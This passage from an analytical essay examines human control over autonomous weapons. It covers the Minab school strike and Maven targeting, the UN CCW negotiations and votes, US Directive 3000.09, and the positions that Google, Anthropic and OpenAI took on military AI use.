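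The reported problem at Minab was an old record, not a misread image, so Maven's general accuracy has little bearing on this strike. According to Pentagon figures from 2024, quoted by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent in bad conditions, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Those figures raise doubts about relying on the software, though newer versions may do better.

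The Pentagon has been slow to explain what happened. On 19 May the head of Central Command said the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). In early July CNN reported, in an article carried by KEYT, that analysts had not begun one of the standard reviews that follow a notable strike. Later that month members of Congress demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). In October the Pentagon was planning to withhold its report until after the November elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026). It had not released the findings by 26 November.

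In October David Petraeus, a retired American general, said he believed that a human had made the final decision to strike the school. He is probably right, and none of the reports says that Maven ordered the attack. But a human would have made the final decision whether the officer had studied the site for an hour or glanced at a list, so we can learn very little about human control from Petraeus's statement.

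### What people objected to, and what they couldn't see

Many people objected to the Minab strike, mostly because of the deaths, the old intelligence and the Pentagon's refusal to publish its findings. Fewer seem to have asked how carefully officers reviewed the other 13,000 or so targets. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts propose more automation as a remedy, with software that would compare military records with public services such as Google Maps and flag anything odd for a person to check. Such a check might well have saved the school, and it would support human review if officers had time to act on the warnings, though at Minab they reportedly ignored the warnings they had.

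The lack of questions about the other targets is weak evidence of erosion because the public knows so little about them. The Pentagon has said how many targets its forces hit, but apparently not how long officers spent on each or how many recommendations they rejected. Campaigners knew roughly how anti-missile guns worked and accepted them anyway, so their silence is stronger evidence, though those guns target missiles rather than people. Many governments that might otherwise object to Ukraine's drones may have stayed silent because they want Ukraine to win. Few of them pressed it hard over landmines either.

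Secrecy also affects which cases become public. Bode and Watts had to build their catalogue from press reports, company material and official factsheets, and they treat it as indicative rather than definite. Armed forces keep many of their rules for opening fire secret, so outsiders may know that a weapon has an automatic mode without knowing whether anyone uses it. Disasters lead to inquiries, but an operator who stops a bad shot may leave no public record, which can make human control look worse than it is. Secrecy can also hide poor control, because a hasty approval that happens to hit the right target attracts no attention.

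Leaks fill some of the gaps, but the people who talk to reporters may have their own interests. An officer who approved a bad target has a reason to blame Maven, and an official who supported buying it has a reason to blame the officer.

The Pentagon may already have records of how long officers take to review targets and how often they reject them. If it published those records for the Iran war, people could use them to decide whether to accept or object to the way officers review targets.

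## What states and companies have committed to in writing

Governments publish far more about the rules they accept for autonomous weapons than about how their officers review targets. A signed promise is poor evidence of how a government will act in war, but it shows what the government feels it has to say in public. Successive drafts are more revealing, because drafters usually remove a phrase only when somebody objects to it. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann distinguish disputes over how a norm applies from disputes over whether it is valid, which helps in reading the drafts.

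### From 2013 to the General Assembly votes

In 2013 Christof Heyns, a UN human rights investigator, called for a moratorium on "lethal autonomous robotics", and that November the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed to discuss the subject. Informal talks began in 2014, and a formal group of governmental experts took over in 2017. At the CCW's 2021 review conference many members wanted to negotiate a treaty, but decisions required consensus, and the members agreed only to continue discussions. In 2023 the members told the group to write "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). This allowed diplomats to work on the wording without deciding whether it would become law.

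The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so no single country can block it. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, has voted on a resolution about autonomous weapons every autumn since 2023. The 2025 figures below come from Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), and the 2026 figures come from Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026).

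| Year | For | Against | Abstaining | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | A report by the Secretary-General on states' views |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Informal consultations in New York |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | That the CCW finish the elements "with a view to future negotiation" |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | That the CCW "advance to negotiations on an instrument" |

Support has held up as the requests have become more demanding. But a yes vote commits a government to little, because Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding and "an instrument" can mean a set of voluntary guidelines.

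The United States voted for the resolution in 2023 and 2024 and against it in 2025 and 2026. The other opponents in 2026 were Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel. The more likely cause of the American switch is the new administration that took office in January 2025. The resolution's wording probably doesn't explain it, because even Stop Killer Robots thought the 2025 text modest, and the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons hadn't changed. The switch suggests that a powerful state's public support for a norm can disappear with one election.

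### What the expert report lost in September

The expert group spent 30 days in formal meetings between 2024 and 2026, under the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch. It worked from a draft, known as the rolling text, that he revised after each round. In March 2026 Russia and the United States were still arguing that existing law was enough, ThePrint reported. In den Bosch said other states wanted new rules to close gaps in accountability, because the law of war places duties on states and individuals, not machines.

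The group adopted its final report early on Saturday 5 September, after the chair had stopped the clock so that the meeting would officially end on Friday. Human Rights Watch lists what was removed from the text and says Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on the changes. The table shows that list beside the 18 December draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025).

| Subject | December 2025 draft | September 2026 report |
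|---|---|---|
| Law that human control must serve | "international law, in particular IHL" (the law of war) | The law of war only |
| Ethics | "due regard for ethical considerations" | Removed |
| Design and development | States must take the rules into account from the design stage | References removed |
| Production and transfer | States "shall refrain" from making, stockpiling or transferring weapons that can't be used lawfully | Removed |
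| Predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability | Not mentioned | In the draft by the final week, then removed |

The paragraph on production and transfer was the first to be cut. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-made transcript of the Thursday session, the chair explains that he removed it because some delegations rejected "shall" as sounding like a treaty, and "should" would have weakened duties that states already had. He left the matter to future negotiations. Austria, Brazil and Belgium said they regretted the removal. Armenia had wanted the text to address the risk that weapons would be diverted to other users.

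At the same session the American delegate praised the draft as a basis for further work and said the remaining work was "really a technical exercise" in stating the law correctly. By Saturday morning the draft no longer contained the references to ethics and reliability. The following week Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had proposed far-reaching changes at the last minute, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the transcript of a preparatory meeting. The Express Tribune (2026) reported that the director of Stop Killer Robots accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text.

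The American argument had some basis. A document that restates law is an odd place for a moral duty, and the chair had already been "detangling legal and ethical obligations" the previous winter, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. But without the ethical wording, little in the text supports the claim that a person must decide on each killing. The law of war doesn't forbid a machine from selecting an enemy soldier whom an army may lawfully kill. The objection to that is moral, and it now has to rest on the Martens clause in the CCW's preamble, which appeals generally to humanity and public conscience.

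The December draft did not contain the strong claim. The closest it came was to list, among other suggested measures, restricting autonomous weapons to "military objects".

Removing design and development from the rules also matters because engineers settle much of the human role when they decide how fast a weapon reacts and what its screen shows. If the rules begin only when somebody uses the weapon, more of the blame for a bad design will fall on its operator. "Traceability" would have meant keeping records that let investigators reconstruct how the weapon chose its target, which outsiders have few other ways to check.

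Delegates disagreed about the reliability wording because no weapon is perfectly predictable. The United Arab Emirates and others asked what standard the text required. Singapore backed a French and Australian proposal to restore "adequately" or "sufficiently", according to the United Nations transcript. Dropping the words ended the argument but left the question about the standard unanswered.

### What the report kept

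States have agreed on a working description of a lethal autonomous weapon, which they can still change. It is the closest they have come to a shared definition in twelve years of talks. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair said the description covers any weapon capable of identifying, selecting and attacking targets by itself, whatever its designers intended. The chair said it also covers cases where people choose only a category of target and the system decides which objects within that category to attack.

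On that reading, the loitering munition launched at the artillery beside the farm is an autonomous weapon, because the operator entered a type of target and a box on the map. A sentry gun with an automatic mode should count too, even if its owner promises never to use it.

The description seems to exclude weapons aimed at a "specific group of targets" that the attackers have themselves identified, such as a particular formation. That exclusion is reasonable for three tanks on a road. But if an army applied it to a battalion spread over several villages, the weapon would be choosing whom to kill and would still fall outside the description.

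The report also kept a requirement for human involvement, though perhaps a weaker one. The December draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", but in September delegates spoke of "control and human judgment". If the adopted text uses that order, "human" may apply only to the judgment, and a government could argue that the text lets software supply the control.

Before Turkey joined the consensus, its delegate said the phrase set no new legal standard and didn't require constant direct human control. She added that the group's work should never become the basis for a binding treaty. Russia told the preparatory meeting that human control was important but that each state should decide what form it takes. It saw no convincing case for new limits and argued that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war.

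These disputes are mostly about how to apply the norm. No participant claimed that humans needn't be responsible. But if each state decides for itself what control means, no state can break the rule, and the practical result is much the same as rejecting it. Russia's point about reducing harm challenges the norm's validity, because it implies that a machine might make a better choice than a human.

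### The decision of 21 November

Automated Decision Research found that by September 76 states wanted to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's text, up from 46 at the end of 2025. Seventy of them belonged to the CCW, a majority of its 128 members. The same organisation counts 130 states that have at some point supported a binding instrument in general. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives a lower count, from halfway through the November conference, probably because it covers fewer countries or uses a stricter reading of what they said.

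In late October, Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador in charge of the subject at the conference, proposed a mandate to negotiate a "draft protocol" by 2028, with fifteen days of talks in each of the two years. A CCW protocol is a treaty that binds the states that accept it. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had wanted twenty-five days of talks and a draft in 2027. Løvold also quotes Stop Killer Robots' warning that a mandate without a specified outcome would be "a meaningless waste of resources".

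The conference adopted a mandate of roughly that kind on 21 November, telling the expert group to draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028. Members will decide only afterwards whether it will be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. According to Jurist, the United States had argued for voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and repeated that existing law covers the weapons.

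Switzerland, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided over the conference, called its result a significant step forward. The Swiss foreign ministry said that consensus had ruled out the immediate mandate for a binding text that most states had asked for, but that progress was still possible despite geopolitical tensions. It also acknowledged that the main work lay ahead (Corriere del Ticino, *Conferenza sui robot killer, per il DFAE è «Un passo avanti significativo»*, 2026). The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had "failed to agree to a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for a binding instrument. Campaigners called the outcome the lowest common denominator (Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026).

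The two sides were comparing the new mandate with different texts. It goes further than the 2023 mandate, since the group will now draft the instrument itself and not just elements of one, but it falls short of Schialer's proposal a month earlier because it omits the word "protocol". The Swiss are right that they couldn't have got more by consensus. But the consensus rule will still apply in 2028, so the countries that prevented a decision this time will be able to do so again.

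A government may want to block a treaty it could simply decline to join, because a treaty can put pressure on states outside it. The United States stayed out of the Ottawa Convention, which bans landmines, but still spent years explaining and limiting its use of mines. Critics could likewise quote a treaty on autonomous weapons against any government, whether or not it had joined.

The two-year mandate also makes it harder for supporters to leave the CCW and negotiate elsewhere, as the landmine campaigners did. Moderate governments have a reason to wait as long as the CCW is formally drafting something, though it adopted its most recent protocol in 2003. Russia said in September that discussing the subject in other forums would be counterproductive.

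### The American directive

The Pentagon issued the first version of Directive 3000.09 in November 2012 and replaced it in January 2023. The central sentence, on "appropriate levels of human judgment", barely changed. Neither version bans any type of autonomous weapon, but both require senior officials to approve certain weapons before development and again before the armed forces field them.

The changes are mainly in the exemptions from that review. The 2012 text exempted human-supervised weapons that defended a base or a crewed ship or vehicle against sudden attack, "with the exception of selecting humans as targets". The 2023 text instead exempts such weapons when they defend against "materiel targets". The effect is about the same, since a weapon that selects people still needs the review, but the exemption no longer explicitly excludes human targets.

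The 2023 text also exempts supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels. The original exemption made sense because a crew might die before anybody could react to an incoming missile. The newer one allows automatic fire to protect a machine. The extension is modest and still covers only fire at objects, but it shows that an exception made to save lives can be widened to serve other purposes.

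Other changes went the opposite way. The 2023 version added the Pentagon's principles for ethical AI, including traceability, one of the four terms cut from the expert report in September. It also set up a working group to advise the officials who conduct the reviews. The revision looks more like maintenance of the standard of human judgment than a retreat from it. Officials were arguing about how to apply the standard, and none of the changes suggests they had stopped believing in it.

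In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to revise the directive again within 90 days. The deadline had passed by the end of September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a new text. According to the Congressional Research Service, the law requires the secretary of defense to tell Congress's defence committees about any change within 30 days. That notice does not have to be public, so the Pentagon could finish a new text without the public knowing at first. Until 2029, a separate law also requires reports to those committees on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

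If the Pentagon issues a new version that keeps the sentence on human judgment but shortens the review, it will have narrowed the norm's application. If it drops the sentence, or replaces it with a test of whether the weapon performs well, it will have adopted the view that human judgment has no special value when a machine does better. The US government, whose wording its allies have borrowed, would then be disputing the norm's validity.

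Some senators have tried to write the requirement of human judgment into law. This suggests they don't trust the directive to last, since a later administration can rewrite it. A statute would be harder to undo, but not necessarily stricter. If Congress copied the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", the armed forces would be as free as they are now to decide what is appropriate.

The planned Autonomous Warfare Command may matter more than any of these phrases. Vincent reported that an internal Pentagon memo has set near-term deadlines for defining it. Creating the command doesn't contest the norm, because its officers could use autonomous weapons and still have a human decide on each attack. But Legro found that what an armed service valued predicted its restraint better than the rules it had signed. Officers in this command would build their careers on autonomous weapons, so they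 would have good reason to object to any rule that kept those weapons out of use. The German submarine arm was in a similar position in 1939.

### Google drops its pledge

Companies entered the debate in 2018, when thousands of Google employees protested against the firm's work on Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that later produced the targeting system used against Iran. Google did not renew the contract and published a list of applications it would not pursue, including weapons whose main purpose is to injure people.

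In February 2025 Google removed from its AI principles the list of applications it would not pursue, which had included weapons. Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior executive, wrote that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. In the new principles, Google promises "appropriate human oversight" and respect for widely accepted principles of international law. A year earlier, OpenAI had deleted a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its policies but continued to forbid customers to develop weapons with its products.

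Google's old rule was fairly clear, since outsiders could usually tell whether the company was building a weapon. The new rule is a standard that Google interprets itself. The executives also defended the change on principle, so the dispute is over whether the old pledge was valid. But that pledge covered all weapons, including those a soldier aims by hand. Dropping it shows that Google became willing to work on weapons, but reveals much less about whether its managers think a machine should decide to kill.

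### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over autonomous weapons. Anthropic already supplied its model, Claude, for classified military work, and the Pentagon wanted contracts that allowed any lawful use. Anthropic refused to give up its exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved.

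Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the refusal in a public statement on 26 February. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that today's AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power them and the necessary safeguards didn't exist. He didn't argue that killing by machine is wrong, and he had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the systems more reliable.

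Pentagon officials replied that a supplier shouldn't decide how the armed forces use a product within the law. They also said they didn't want weapons that operate without human involvement. So neither side defended what the contract would have permitted. By Finnemore and Sikkink's test of public justification, the norm still influenced what American officials felt able to say, even though they resisted putting a promise in the contract.

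The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the secretary of defense, Pete Hegseth, said he would label the company a supply-chain risk, a designation meant to keep unsafe suppliers out of military work. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding that the government was probably punishing the company for its public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case. These cases were about free speech and procurement law, so even a complete victory for Anthropic wouldn't establish a rule about weapons.

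Other companies accepted the Pentagon's terms. Elon Musk's xAI agreed to any lawful use on classified systems. OpenAI announced an agreement within hours of Trump's order and said it shared Anthropic's concern about autonomous weapons. The passage OpenAI published bars the Pentagon from using the company's models to direct such weapons independently "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

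That clause is weaker than it sounds, because Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a human to approve each attack. A weapon that had passed the senior review might satisfy the clause. OpenAI answered that the contract refers to the policies in force when it was signed, so later changes to the directive wouldn't weaken the contract. It also said its models would run only in data centres, not on weapons. This would prevent them from operating a drone that has lost its communications link, but a model in a data centre could still select targets and send them to a connected drone. In April, Google reached an agreement that, according to The Information, discourages the use of its models in autonomous weapons without human oversight but gives the company no veto over lawful operations.

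Anthropic's refusal gives the norm only limited support, for two reasons. First, it rests on the models being unreliable, so it should lapse if they become reliable enough, and AI has been improving quickly. Many Americans in the survey experiments held similarly conditional views of autonomous weapons. Second, one supplier's refusal restrains an army only if the other suppliers also refuse, and a rival announced an agreement the day after Amodei's statement.

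The episode still had some effect. It forced the Pentagon to deny publicly that it wanted such weapons, and OpenAI evidently thought its customers and staff would expect some limit. But a rule about killing is fragile if it depends on a company's terms, because managers can change them without a vote, as Google did, and most of the public will never see the contract.

### The one rule that China and the United States share

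On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The commitment appears as one sentence in the accounts of their conversation and provides for no inspections or penalties. It is still clearer than anything the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) has produced in twelve years.

Part of the reason is that the rule covers so little. A nuclear attack begins with one recognisable decision by a national leader, so the two presidents didn't have to define a weapon or say how much human judgment is appropriate. If a computer ordered a launch, everyone would agree that somebody had broken the rule. With a loitering munition, people make several smaller decisions before it attacks, and they could reasonably disagree about which of them was the decision to kill.

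The promise also required little sacrifice. No leader wants a machine that can start a nuclear war without human approval, and handing over that decision would bring little military benefit. The United States, Britain and France had already made similar commitments in 2022, and Congress wrote the principle into American policy in the defence act for 2025. The 1899 promise on gas shells also required little sacrifice at first, and it failed once gas became useful. It is hard to imagine automated nuclear launch becoming attractive in the same way, except to a country that feared losing its leaders in a first strike. The Soviet Union had that fear and built Perimeter, a system to pass on launch orders if its commanders were dead, though it reportedly kept a few officers in the chain. Russia took no part in the Lima statement.

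Neither government has openly disputed the sentence since, but how it applies to the steps before the decision remains unsettled. A president who learns of incoming missiles may have only minutes to respond, and software may already have detected the launch, classified it as genuine and ranked the possible replies. The Lima statement would allow all of that as long as a human gave the order.
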